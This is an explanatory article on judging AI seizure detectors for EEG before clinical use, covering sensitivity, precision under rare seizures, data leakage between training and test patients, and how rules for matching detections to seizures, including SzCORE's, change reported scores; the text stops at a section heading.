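# Judging AI Seizure Detectors Before Deployment: Detection Accuracy and Clinical Usefulness

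## What does an AI seizure detector do, and who acts on its output?

An AI seizure detector is software that scans an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and marks or announces the stretches that look like seizures. Hospitals usually record EEG through electrodes on the scalp, about twenty of them in the standard layout, and a recording can run for days. Specialists who can read EEG are scarce, especially at night, and detectors are meant to make up for part of that shortage. Developers mostly judge a detector by how well its marks agree with those experts made on the same recording. It is harder to determine how well that agreement predicts the care a hospital's patients will get.

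### Seizures that only the EEG shows

A seizure is a passing disturbance of behaviour, movement or awareness caused by abnormal, excessive or synchronous activity of nerve cells. An electrographic seizure is one visible in the EEG, with or without outward signs. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024) sets out the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society criteria that intensive-care EEG readers follow. The EEG shows a seizure if sharp discharges repeat faster than 2.5 times a second for at least ten seconds, or if a pattern of any kind evolves for at least ten seconds. A pattern evolves when its frequency, shape or location changes unmistakably at least twice in a row in the same direction. Many patterns in very sick patients nearly meet these criteria.

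Status epilepticus is a medical emergency in which a seizure lasts too long or seizures recur too close together. A convulsive seizure meets the definition after five minutes and is likely to cause lasting brain damage after thirty. A nonconvulsive seizure meets it after ten minutes and may cause lasting damage after about an hour, though that second threshold is much less certain. When judged by EEG alone, status epilepticus is ten continuous minutes of seizure activity, or seizures that total at least 20% of any hour. Several detectors report this kind of percentage, called seizure burden, which is the share of a stated period that seizure activity occupies.

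Most seizures in intensive care do not cause convulsions. *Detection of electrographic seizures with continuous EEG monitoring in critically ill patients* (Claassen, Mayer and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the records of 570 patients monitored for hidden seizures or an unexplained loss of alertness. Of the 110 who had seizures, 101 had only nonconvulsive ones during monitoring. Cleveland Clinic's *Sharper guidance for targeting continuous EEG monitoring of critically ill patients* describes similar results in a later group of 1,123 adults: 19.1% had seizures, and 89.3% of those seizures were nonconvulsive. Doctors had selected all these patients for monitoring, so the 19% rate does not apply to intensive care patients in general. The rate also varied widely among monitored patients. In the 2004 study, 56% of comatose patients had seizures, compared with 12% of the rest.

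The specialists in that study reviewed the recordings at least twice a day, not continuously, so a seizure could go unseen for hours even in a patient wearing electrodes to detect it. Patients without electrodes can wait longer. Bitar and colleagues cite a group of 23 emergency patients with nonconvulsive status epilepticus, ten of whom were diagnosed more than a day after admission.

Staff who rely on watching newborns miss many seizures and suspect others that are not there. *Clinical implementation of a neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (Temko, Marnane and colleagues, 2015) reports that only about a third of newborn seizures show outwardly. The review *Neonatal Seizures* cites a study of 426 newborns with suspected seizures, in which 62% had at least one seizure that only the EEG showed. In *The Frequency of Clinical Seizures in Paroxysmal Events*, a study of 64 newborns, doctors and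 nurses recorded 309 suspected seizures, and the EEG confirmed 63. Jitteriness was the most common movement among the suspected seizures.

### From voltage to alarm

For example, Temko and colleagues built a detector for newborns and published its steps. It reads eight channels, each the difference in voltage between two electrodes. A filter first removes activity faster than about 13 cycles a second, because newborn seizures lie below that. The software then divides the signal into eight-second windows, with a new one starting every four seconds. For each window, it computes 55 numbers that describe features such as the signal's frequency content and regularity. A classifier trained on expert-labelled recordings turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. It scores each channel separately because a newborn's seizure may appear in only one.

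A moving average then smooths the scores over time, so that one odd window is less likely to trigger a detection. The software compares the highest smoothed score among the channels with a threshold. It joins neighbouring windows above the threshold into an event, a continuous stretch marked as one seizure. Finally, it extends each event at both ends by a margin called a collar, to make up for the lag from smoothing and for the faint start and finish of many seizures. The collar improves the written record but doesn't help a live alarm, which cannot go off before the score crosses the threshold.

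Newer detectors differ mainly in the middle of this chain. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, ran 28 algorithms on the same recordings. All followed the same broad sequence of preparing the signal, running a model and cleaning up the model's output. Seventeen used deep learning, mostly on the filtered signal itself rather than on the hand-built features that older designs use. Window lengths ranged from a few seconds to a few minutes. During clean-up, some algorithms merged events that were close together and some discarded short ones. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) uses a stricter rule, accepting a detection only when at least eight of ten consecutive segments look like seizure. This removes many isolated false detections, but it can also erase a brief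 seizure, and it delays any live alarm until eight positive segments have come in.

The threshold sets the detector's operating point, which is its trade-off between missed seizures and false alarms. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more seizures but raises more false alarms. Temko and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends on the medical, economic and social consequences of treating a baby who has no seizures and of overlooking one who does. The same detector may therefore suit one ward but raise too many false alarms for another.

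Detectors also differ in what they show people. A yes/no trace needs no training to read but hides how close the call was, while a probability trace shows the detector's confidence and leaves someone to judge every bump. After surveying five neonatologists, Temko and colleagues chose to show both. Software from Ceribell, a US company that sells a ten-electrode EEG headband, also sends a notification when detected seizure activity reaches a burden of 10%, 50% or 90%. The notification may come up to several minutes after the seizure starts, according to the file on which the US device regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared the software.

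### Four people who act on the output

A neurologist reading a long recording afterwards is under the least time pressure. The recording often comes from an epilepsy monitoring unit, a ward where patients spend days under video and EEG, and the detector marks where to look. Under FDA's *TPLC*, a database entry that defines this class of software, all output is subject to verification by a qualified user. A false mark takes up a little of that user's time. If the detector misses a seizure, a user who pages through the whole recording may still find it, but one who jumps from mark to mark will not, and the seizure is then left out of the count that partly determines diagnosis and drug doses.

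Timing matters much more to a nurse answering a bedside alarm. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for scoring detectors, describes the purpose of live detection as alerting staff to a seizure still under way so that they can step in promptly. If the detector misses a seizure, it continues unattended, possibly until the next scheduled EEG review. A false alarm interrupts other work, and repeated false alarms may slow the response to later alarms. In a newborn unit, a false alarm may also lead to a drug the baby does not need. An alarm that sounds after the seizure has stopped is of little use to the nurse, though most scoring methods would still count it as a success.

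An emergency doctor with a confused or unresponsive patient needs to know whether the patient is in status epilepticus, and often has nobody at hand who reads EEG. The FDA (2023) cleared Ceribell's Status Epilepticus Monitor to give this yes-or-no answer for the whole patient, as one input to the treatment decision. The clearance excludes epilepsy monitoring units. A miss is dangerous because the falsely reassured doctor looks for another cause while the seizure continues. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From prehospital care to the emergency department* that benzodiazepines, the first-line drugs, work less well the later they are given. A false alarm can lead to sedatives that depress breathing and lower blood pressure, and in the worst case to a breathing tube and an intensive-care bed for someone who was not seizing.

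Luo and colleagues therefore want the output used for triage. A low burden threshold, around 10%, suits screening, and a reading above 90% is reason to call a neurologist at once, but treatment should not start on either result until the patient has been examined. Fornari Caprara, Rissardo and colleagues (2026) note in *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus* that systems with ten or fewer electrodes can miss seizures confined to one part of the brain, so a "no" from a device like the headband is weaker evidence than a "no" from a full EEG.

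At home, the patient or a carer acts on the detector's output, with no professional nearby. The detector can call for help, and it can keep a more reliable seizure count than memory does, which the doctor uses to adjust treatment. A missed seizure may leave someone alone when they need protection, and it makes the count inaccurate. False alarms wake the household and can put people off wearing the device. Calling for help also requires speed. REMI-AI, which reads EEG from small wearable sensors, analyses the latest five minutes on a rolling basis. Innolitics' *REMI-AI Rapid Detection Module (REMI-AI RDM)*, a copy of the regulatory text, warns that notifications may lag detection by up to several minutes. Such a delay is harmless for counting seizures, but it may prevent a carer from arriving during a two-minute convulsion.

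### The standard accuracy measures

Nearly all the usual measures come from a two-by-two table that compares the detector's output with a reference standard, the experts' labels. The FDA's file on the Status Epilepticus Monitor contains a real example. The company ran the software on stored EEGs from 350 adults at six hospitals, and neurologists decided by majority which patients had been in status epilepticus.

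| | Experts: status epilepticus | Experts: no status epilepticus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector: yes** | 10 true positives (TP) | 21 false positives (FP) | 31 |
| **Detector: no** | 0 false negatives (FN) | 319 true negatives (TN) | 319 |
| **Total** | 10 | 340 | 350 |

- Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the detector finds, is TP / (TP + FN) = 10/10 = 100%.
- Specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unmarked, is TN / (TN + FP) = 319/340 = 94%.
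- Precision, the share of its positive answers that are true, is TP / (TP + FP) = 10/31 = 32%.
- Negative predictive value, the share of its negative answers that are correct, is TN / (TN + FN) = 319/319 = 100%.
- F1 combines two of these: 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision) = 0.49.

The 21 false alarms produce a specificity of 94% but a precision of 32%, because only ten of the 350 patients had the condition. The perfect sensitivity is also based on only those ten patients. A detector with a true sensitivity of 75% would still catch all ten about once in eighteen tries (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). A miss and a false alarm lower F1 by the same amount, though hardly anyone in an emergency department would consider them equally serious.

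This table counts patients, but researchers also count windows or events, and "sensitivity" means something different in each case. When they count events, they can't fill in the true-negative cell, because non-seizures can't be counted as separate events. The SzCORE standard therefore replaces specificity with false alarms per day. Dan and colleagues used this scoring to compare 28 algorithms from the winter of 2024–25 on 4,360 hours of continuous recording from 65 patients. The best reached a sensitivity of 37%, a precision of 29% and an F1 of 32%, with 1.34 false alarms a day. Continuous recording is a much harder test than sorting clips, which are short pieces of EEG cut out and labelled in advance.

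Another measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is meant to avoid the choice of threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold moves from its highest setting to its lowest. AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen seizure window scores higher than a randomly chosen non-seizure window. Temko and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.95 to 0.97 for their newborn detector across several tests.

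They also show that researchers can compute an average AUC over patients in two ways. Suppose one baby's windows score 0.1 at rest and 0.4 in seizure, and another's score 0.5 at rest and 0.9 in seizure. The first method averages the babies' individual AUCs, which gives 1 because the scores separate seizure from rest perfectly within each baby. But no single threshold works for both babies, because any threshold low enough to catch the first baby's seizures also marks the second baby's resting EEG as seizure. The second method averages sensitivity and specificity over the babies at each shared threshold, then computes the area under the resulting curve, which gives 0.75. The first figure suits a doctor who watches a probability trace and learns each baby's baseline. The second better reflects how an alarm with one fixed threshold for the ward will perform.

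Even the better-chosen figure measures only how well the detector's output agrees with labels, while a hospital deciding whether to turn the detector on needs to know how it will change care. Among the 340 patients without status epilepticus in the FDA's file, 94 had seizures or other seizure-like activity and 246 had none, but the table counts a false positive the same way in both groups. The new software ran on stored recordings, so nobody treated these patients based on its output. The table therefore cannot show whether the ten true cases would have received drugs sooner, or how many of the 21 others would have been sedated unnecessarily.

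## Why can a detector with 99% specificity still be wrong most of the time?

In the 350-patient test, precision was only 32% because status epilepticus was rare. In most long EEG recordings, seizures are rarer still. A detector with 99% specificity classifies almost every window correctly, but most of the windows it marks as seizures may still be false detections, because a 1% error rate on thousands of non-seizure windows can produce enough false detections to outnumber the true ones from a few dozen seizure windows. Tests on clips rarely show this problem because clip collections usually contain a far larger share of seizure activity than a ward's recordings do.

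### How a recording becomes a set of clips

One widely used collection, from the University of Bonn, holds 500 single-channel clips of 23.6 seconds each. *Residual and bidirectional LSTM for epileptic seizure detection* describes how the Bonn team cut them from longer recordings after inspecting the signal for artefacts, which are voltages from muscles, movement or loose electrodes rather than the brain. A hundred clips contain seizure activity. Another 200 were recorded from the scalps of five healthy volunteers, and the remaining 200 were recorded between seizures from electrodes inside the brains of five epilepsy patients. The seizure clips also come from inside the brain, so software that separates them from the volunteers' clips may partly be distinguishing between types of electrode. *XGBoost Classification of Epileptic EEG Using Nonlinear Dynamical Features and SHAP* uses the same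 clips and cautions that they are not equivalent to an independent group of patients awaiting diagnosis.

Researchers also make clips from public long-term recordings. For *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024), Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues started with about 128 hours of EEG from 14 adults in Siena. They kept all 47 minutes of seizure and took an equal amount of non-seizure EEG from the start of each patient's recordings. Seizure made up about 0.6% of the original recordings and 50% of the clips. The 126 hours they left out presumably held most of the patients' sleep, meals and movement, which are common sources of false alarms.

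Some teams also discard the stretches of EEG on which experts disagree, although a bedside detector has to classify those too. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, examined the labels that three experts gave to recordings of 79 newborns in Helsinki. All three marked seizure in 9.8% of the samples, and one or two of them did so in another 8.6%. Keeping only unanimous labels would therefore discard almost half of the EEG that at least one expert marked as seizure.

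### From specificity to precision

Let p be the share of windows that contain seizure. Out of N windows, p × N contain seizure, and the detector marks a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − p) × N contain none, and the detector wrongly marks a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the true marks by all the marks gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

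Suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity analyzes a 24-hour recording. The recording consists of 8,640 ten-second windows, and 30 of them (five minutes in total) contain seizure. The table compares the detector's results on this recording with its results on a balanced set of clips.

| | 24-hour recording | Balanced clips |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure windows | 30 | 1,000 |
| Non-seizure windows | 8,610 | 1,000 |
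| True detections (95% of seizure windows) | about 28 | 950 |
| False detections (1% of non-seizure windows) | about 86 | 10 |
| Precision | 25% | 99% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Its number of true detections per false one is the product of two ratios:

true / false = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [seizure windows / non-seizure windows]

The first ratio, 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, depends on the detector. The second depends on the recording and is 1 for the balanced clips but 1/287 for the full day.

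This second ratio varies widely between real collections. Kljajic and colleagues give about six non-seizure samples per seizure sample for the short Helsinki recordings, and about 50 for longer recordings of newborns in Cork. The example detector would have a precision of 94% in Helsinki and 66% in Cork. Seizures are rarer in CHB-MIT, a public collection that many developers use, which contains 980 hours of EEG from 23 children with epilepsy. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) divides it into 117,553 units of 30 seconds, of which 0.456% contain seizure. The example detector's precision would be 30% there. These children were in hospital because they had frequent, drug-resistant seizures, so precision could be lower on a ward that monitors patients on weaker suspicion.

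Even if the detector found every seizure window in the 24-hour recording, its precision would rise only from 25% to 26%. Reaching 50% precision would require a specificity of about 99.7%, and reaching 90% precision would require about 99.96%. Accuracy, the share of all windows judged correctly, is misleading here. The example detector's accuracy over the day is 99.0%, while software that never marked anything would score 99.7%.

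The calculation also assumes that the 99% specificity measured on clips will hold on the ward. If artefacts that the clip-makers removed lowered specificity to 97% there, the detector would wrongly flag about 258 windows a day and its precision would fall to 10%.

### From false windows to false alarms

Staff respond to alarms, and 86 false windows can produce very different numbers of them. If every false window is isolated, the detector raises 86 false alarms. But false windows often cluster, because a loose electrode or a spell of chewing can disturb the signal for minutes. Suppose 72 of the 86 fall into six two-minute runs and the other 14 are scattered. Joining neighbouring windows into single events leaves 20 false alarms. If the software also requires three consecutive positive windows before raising an alarm, the 14 isolated windows no longer trigger any, and six false alarms remain.

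Counting by event instead of by window can make a detector look better or worse. If the 30 seizure windows belong to a single five-minute seizure and the 86 false windows are scattered, the detector has found one seizure and raised 86 false alarms, so its event precision is about 1%. If the seizure windows belong to three seizures and the false windows cluster into six alarms, event precision is 33%. Window precision is 25% in both cases.

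False positives also cluster in published results. In *A Multimodal Pre-trained Network for Integrated EEG-Video Seizure Detection* (2026), a study of preclinical laboratory monitoring rather than hospital patients, an EEG-only detector had a specificity of 97.2% on one-second segments. It therefore wrongly flagged about 100 seconds per hour of non-seizure recording. It raised only 2.5 false alarms an hour (still 60 a day), so the average false alarm could have lasted up to about 40 seconds.

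The drop is much larger in seizure prediction, where the aim is to warn of a seizure before it starts rather than detect one already under way. In *CG-MambaNet*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a warning as correct if it came within the 30 minutes before a seizure. On recordings from 22 CHB-MIT cases, they reported 112.4 false predictions an hour when they counted ten-second windows and 0.32 when they counted events, a 351-fold reduction.

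Merging accounts for only part of that reduction. Chen and colleagues first averaged the risk score over the previous 60 seconds. An alarm began only after the average had stayed above the threshold for 30 seconds, and ended only after it had stayed below for 60. The averaging and the 30-second rule remove many scattered false windows. The exact size of the reduction is also uncertain, because their reported window specificity of 76.5% implies about 85 false windows an hour rather than 112. They computed the event rate on stored recordings, leaving out the four hours on either side of every seizure and any window with very high voltages, both of which a live device would have to handle.

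A low event count can also hide long alarms. If all 112 false windows an hour had fallen inside the 0.32 false alarms, each alarm would have lasted almost an hour. The filtering probably made them much shorter, but the event rate alone isn't enough to tell how much. Kljajic and colleagues describe the extreme case of a detector that marks seizure continuously. It would catch every seizure and might register only one false detection.

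In *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection*, Mehrabi, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2026) report both window-level errors and daily false alarms for a real detector. Their better network wrongly marked 130 of roughly 4,000 half-second non-seizure windows as seizure. At that rate, a full day of overlapping windows would contain about 11,000 false positives. When they replayed continuous CHB-MIT recordings and required ten positive windows in a row for an alarm, they counted 0.62 false alarms a day. The ten-window rule would remove many of the false positives, but the gap is so large that the two sets of EEG may also have differed in difficulty. About a quarter of the windows in the first set contained seizure, far more than in the continuous recordings.

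The choice of unit changes sensitivity as well. Ziyabari, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events*, point out that counting by window gives long seizures more weight. Suppose a patient has one seizure of 1,000 seconds and two of ten seconds each. A detector that finds only the long one has a sensitivity of 98% by time but 33% by event. A doctor would care more about the 98% figure when assessing seizure burden and the 33% figure when counting seizures.

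### Measures that change when seizures are rare

Kljajic and colleagues used simulated labels to test how common performance measures change as seizures become rarer. They created an artificial record of seizure and non-seizure samples and flipped 10% of the labels of each kind, which fixed sensitivity and specificity at 90%. They then increased the number of non-seizure samples per seizure sample from 1 to 50. AUC stayed at 0.9, while false positives rose from a small fraction of the number of true positives to more than five for every true positive.

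The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell. It uses all four cells of the two-by-two table:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It equals 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for marks unrelated to the labels and −1 for complete disagreement. Applying the standard formulas to the simulation's settings gives these values:

| Measure | 1:1 | 10:1 | 50:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
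| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| MCC | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Pearson's correlation, which extends MCC to probability scores, also fell in the simulation. So did the correlation between detected and true seizure burden, which matters because doctors may use burden to judge how serious a patient's condition is. The simulated samples were independent, unlike real EEG samples, so the experiment can't show how event counts behave.

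Kljajic and colleagues also scored a published detector on the Helsinki newborns. Its AUC was 0.908, but its sensitivity and precision were both 73% and its MCC was 0.70. If its sensitivity and 96.7% specificity stayed the same at the 50:1 ratio of the Cork recordings, its precision would drop to about 31%.

AUC doesn't depend on how common seizures are, and whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues chose AUC as their main measure partly because it is "robust to class imbalance", the same property that Kljajic and colleagues criticise. This property makes AUC useful for comparing detectors tested on different collections. Precision and MCC lack this advantage because a value measured at one hospital doesn't apply to another with fewer seizures. But a hospital has to deal with the false detections that its own seizure rate produces, and AUC doesn't reflect these.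 Kljajic and colleagues therefore recommend reporting MCC or a similar measure together with sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values.

Another measure is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. A detector that guesses at random scores p, the share of units labelled as seizure, rather than the 0.5 it would score on ROC AUC. For the CHB-MIT units in *NeurDuo-EEG*, p is 0.0046, so a score of 0.3 is far better than chance, even though it looks poor beside a ROC AUC of 0.9. *NeuroAtlas* (2026) instead averages the share of seizures found over a range of permitted false-alarm rates, starting at 0.1 an hour.

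High specificity can also come from marking almost no windows as positive. The predictor in *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026) had a window specificity near 99.9% and a window sensitivity of 0.1%. Marking one window in a thousand at random would give the same figures. The low sensitivity was partly intended, because the software suppresses most positive windows to limit false alarms. But the window AUC of 0.487 was also no better than chance.

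### When the same patient is in the training and test data

Clip tests can also overstate sensitivity and specificity. Developers often pool clips from all patients and split them randomly into training and test sets. Clips from the same patient then end up in both sets, a fault known as data leakage. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that EEG segments recorded close together share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and background brain state. A model can learn these features of particular recordings instead of features that indicate seizures in any patient.

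Brookshire and colleagues measured the effect on their balanced Siena clips. They trained the same network in two ways, first dividing 1.5-second segments at random and then keeping each patient's segments in one set. Accuracy was 79.1% with the random division and 65.1% on new patients. Guessing gives 50% on balanced clips, so the accuracy above chance fell by about half. When they used a network to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 53.0%, no better than chance. Leakage probably inflated accuracy more in that task because all of a person's segments had the same label, so the network could get the label right by recognising the person, whereas in the seizure task each patient supplied both seizure and non-seizure segments.

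Only 17 of the 63 studies of EEG and deep learning that Brookshire and colleagues reviewed clearly avoided this fault, including five of the 21 that dealt only with seizures. Some of the others trained a separate model for each patient, which is legitimate if the detector will be used that way. For such detectors, the SzCORE standard of Dan and colleagues requires all the training data to come from before the test data, while for detectors meant to work on any patient, it requires different patients in the two sets. The problem persists in recent work on a related task, telling people with epilepsy from people without it. In *Operational Transformer*, accuracy fell from 99.99% with ordinary cross-validation to 84.74% when the test person was absent from training, and specificity fell from 100% to 92%.

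Keeping test patients out of the training set is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee a sound test. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) audits a way of preparing CHB-MIT that at least 14 papers share. It separates the patients, but only two are in the test set. Of the 252 test windows labelled as seizure, 206 are extra, overlapping windows cut from the same few seizures. These raise the share of positive windows from about 0.3% to 1.5%, which makes high precision easier to reach. The labelling rule also requires a seizure to start or end inside a window, so windows in the middle of a long seizure count as non-seizure. Among the regular, non-overlapping windows that contained seizure, 61% had the wrong label.

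Two patients are also too few for a stable result. In one comparison on this test, Johny and Sankoorikal found that a simple classifier scored an AUC of 0.55 with features from a network trained on EEG and 0.90 with features from the same network with random weights. The advantage of the random weights disappeared when they rotated which patients were used for testing.

### What clip tests are good for

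Ziyabari and colleagues defend tests on labelled data as a practical necessity. Trials with users are slow and expensive, while developers need to score each new version quickly and see small differences between versions. With a fixed set of clips, developers can test every version on the same material, and anyone with the data can repeat the test. Because seizures are rare, using clips also greatly reduces the amount of recording to process. At 30 seizure windows a day, a developer would have to process about 33 days of continuous recording to test a detector on 1,000 of them.

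Balanced data are also appropriate for training, because a model trained on data with almost no seizures may fail to detect them. Chen and colleagues balanced their training and validation data but not the windows from their test patients.

A developer can estimate precision on a ward from a balanced test by putting the measured sensitivity and specificity into the formula with the ward's own seizure share. This works only if the non-seizure clips are a random sample of ordinary recording, artefacts included, and if there are enough of them. Ten errors in 1,000 independent clips are compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For the 24-hour recording in the example, the precision could then be between 15% and 38%. To narrow that range, a developer needs much more non-seizure EEG, which continuous recordings supply.

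## How should a detection be matched with a real seizure?

On a continuous recording, a detector's marks rarely start and stop exactly where the experts' marks do. Counting hits and false alarms therefore requires a rule for deciding which marks belong to which seizures, and the choice of rule can change the results a great deal. In *Validation of Temporal Scoring Metrics for Automatic Seizure Detection*, Shah, Obeid and colleagues (2020) scored one detector's output on the same hospital recordings in several ways. Comparing short slices of time gave a sensitivity of 52% and 1,301 false alarms a day. Counting whole seizures gave 43% and 11 a day, and a rule with partial credit for partly detected seizures gave 36% and 17 a day.

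### One seizure and three imperfect detections

Suppose experts mark a seizure that lasts 100 seconds, and three detectors respond to it differently:

- The early detector marks 20 seconds, from 25 seconds before the seizure's marked start to 5 seconds before it. It may have picked up faint early changes and then lost them when the patient's muscles tensed.
- The partial detector marks only the last 30 seconds.
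- The fragmented detector marks three 20-second pieces, with ten-second gaps between them.

Sample-based scoring compares the two sets of marks moment by moment. SzCORE, the proposed scoring standard, gives each second one label and counts it as seizure if more than half of it lies within the marked event. By this measure, the early detector marks 20 seconds falsely and none correctly, the partial detector finds 30% of the seizure, and the fragmented detector finds 60%.

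Any-overlap scoring counts a seizure as found if any part of a detection overlaps it, and counts a detection that overlaps no seizure as a false alarm. Under the strict form of this rule, the partial and fragmented detectors each get full credit, and the extra fragments don't count as false alarms. The early detector gets one miss and one false alarm, although its detection came within five seconds of the seizure.

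Time-aligned event scoring, which Ziyabari and colleagues proposed as a compromise, gives every seizure equal weight but awards fractions:

true positive = seconds of the seizure detected / length of the seizure

false negative = 1 − true positive

false positive = seconds wrongly marked / length of the seizure, up to a maximum of 1

A detection that began halfway through the example seizure and continued for 80 seconds after it ended would score 0.5 true positives, 0.5 false negatives and 0.8 false positives. A detection that does not overlap the seizure at all counts as one full false positive.

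| Detector | Sample-based | Strict any-overlap | Time-aligned | SzCORE events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0% found, 20 false seconds | missed, 1 false alarm | 0 found, 1 false alarm | found |
| Partial | 30% found | found | 0.3 found | found |
| Fragmented | 60% found | found | 0.6 found | found |

The last column uses SzCORE's event rules, which add tolerances to any-overlap scoring. Under these rules, all three detectors get the same full score as one that marked the seizure perfectly.

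The most useful column depends on who will use the output. For a neurologist who jumps from mark to mark in a long recording, all three detectors are good enough, because each leads to the seizure. If the software reports seizure burden, the partial detector understates it by 70%, and only the sample-based and time-aligned scores reflect that. For a nurse waiting for an alarm, the partial detector is more than a minute late, but none of the four columns distinguishes a late detection from one that starts on time and misses a later part of the seizure. Ziyabari and colleagues describe a matching rule that accepted a detection only within two minutes of the seizure's onset and counted anything later as false.

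The choice of rule also affects which detectors look better. Ziyabari and colleagues ran five systems on recordings from 50 patients at Temple University Hospital. By any overlap, one system found 31% of the seizures but only 10% of the total seizure time, so it probably missed most of the longer seizures. Another found a similar share of the seizures, 39%, but 65% of the seizure time. Shah and colleagues later examined 16 entries to the 2020 Neureka challenge, a public competition that used time-aligned scoring. Across those entries, sensitivity by time slices had a correlation of 0.91 with time-aligned sensitivity but only 0.61 with any-overlap sensitivity.

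Time-aligned scoring credits a long detection that covers several seizures with only the first and counts the others as missed, which penalizes detectors that mark long stretches. But Ziyabari and colleagues don't apply this rule consistently. In one of their worked examples, a single detection covers half of one seizure and all of the next two. They award it 2.5 true positives, though their rule would give 0.5. A scheme borrowed from keyword search in speech is harsher on fragments. It pairs each seizure with one detection, so two of the fragmented detector's three pieces would count as false alarms. Ziyabari and colleagues considered that too severe for seizures.

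### The SzCORE rules

SzCORE asks developers to report both sample-based and event-based results. Dan and colleagues recommend these settings for events:

| Rule | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap | any, however short | to favour sensitivity |
| Tolerance before the seizure | 30 seconds | experts can't place a gradual onset exactly, and an early alarm may help the patient |
| Tolerance after the seizure | 60 seconds | the end is also hard to place, and a mark that runs on does little harm in many uses |
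| Merging | join events less than 90 seconds apart | most seizures don't follow each other that closely; 90 is the sum of the two tolerances |
| Splitting | cut events longer than 5 minutes | single seizures rarely last longer, and longer ones count as status epilepticus |

The scorer has to merge events before splitting long ones, because otherwise the pieces of a long event, which touch each other, would be merged again. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse EEG, follows SzCORE's order and specifies the later steps. After splitting, the scorer widens each expert-marked event by the tolerances. Each widened event that overlaps a detection counts as one true positive, even if several detections overlap it. Each detection that overlaps no widened event is a false positive.

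*Library for measuring performance of time series classification*, the PyPI documentation for SzCORE's scoring software, gives an example in which a detector makes four marks on a 66-minute recording containing three seizures. One mark fits its seizure exactly. Another starts two minutes early and covers only the first two minutes of a five-minute seizure. A third starts 30 seconds after a seizure has ended, and the fourth is not near any seizure. Under the event rules, the detector has a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 75%, but when the same output is scored second by second, these fall to 55% and 57%.

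Each rule has a drawback. The tolerance after the seizure gives full credit to an alarm that starts up to a minute after the patient has stopped seizing. Merging turns two seizures a minute apart into one, so a detector that finds either gets credit for both, and a doctor counting seizures would get the wrong number. It also counts two false alarms 80 seconds apart as one, though a nurse may have to walk to the bed twice. Splitting makes the score depend on how much of the seizure the detector marks, but only for long seizures. A 20-minute seizure becomes four events, so a detector that marks only the first four minutes gets credit for one of the four, while marking one second of a four-minute seizure would earn full credit.

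Dan and colleagues call their settings "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and suggest that users adapt them. Software that triggers prompt treatment needs tighter timing than software for reviewing recordings afterwards. But if two developers each adapt the settings to their own purpose, their scores are no longer comparable.

### What happens if a detector marks everything

Any-overlap scoring has a loophole for the detector Kljajic and colleagues warn about, which marks seizure continuously. This detector finds every seizure and produces at most one false alarm a day. On a day with a seizure it produces none, because its one long detection overlaps a real seizure.

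Splitting closes most of this gap because a fully marked day becomes 288 five-minute detections. If the day contains one 100-second seizure, the widened seizure lasts 190 seconds and overlaps one or two of them, leaving at least 286 false alarms. STORM, an entry to the SzCORE challenge, came close to this, with a sensitivity of 99%, a precision of 1% and 290 false alarms a day. The count can exceed 288 because the organisers scored files of roughly an hour, and a leftover piece shorter than five minutes still counts as a whole event.

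A false mark counts as one false alarm whether it lasts ten seconds or five minutes, so a detector can still raise its sensitivity by stretching every mark to five minutes. Longer marks are more likely to touch a seizure, and stretching them adds no false alarms. Suppose software places 29 five-minute marks across the day without looking at the EEG. The marks would cover 10% of the time but find about 16% of 100-second seizures, because of the tolerances and the any-overlap rule. With 22 marks a day, the software would find about 12%. One challenge entry, Gradient Boost v3, had a sensitivity of 10% with 22 false alarms a day. Its marks may have been much shorter than five minutes, in which case chance would account for less of its sensitivity, but the event score alone can't rule out that it was close to guessing.

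Sample-based precision exposes both tricks. If seizures occupy 0.1% of the day, a detector that marks the whole day as seizure has a sample-based precision of 0.1%. This is a good reason to follow SzCORE's advice to publish both kinds of score.

### The SzCORE challenge

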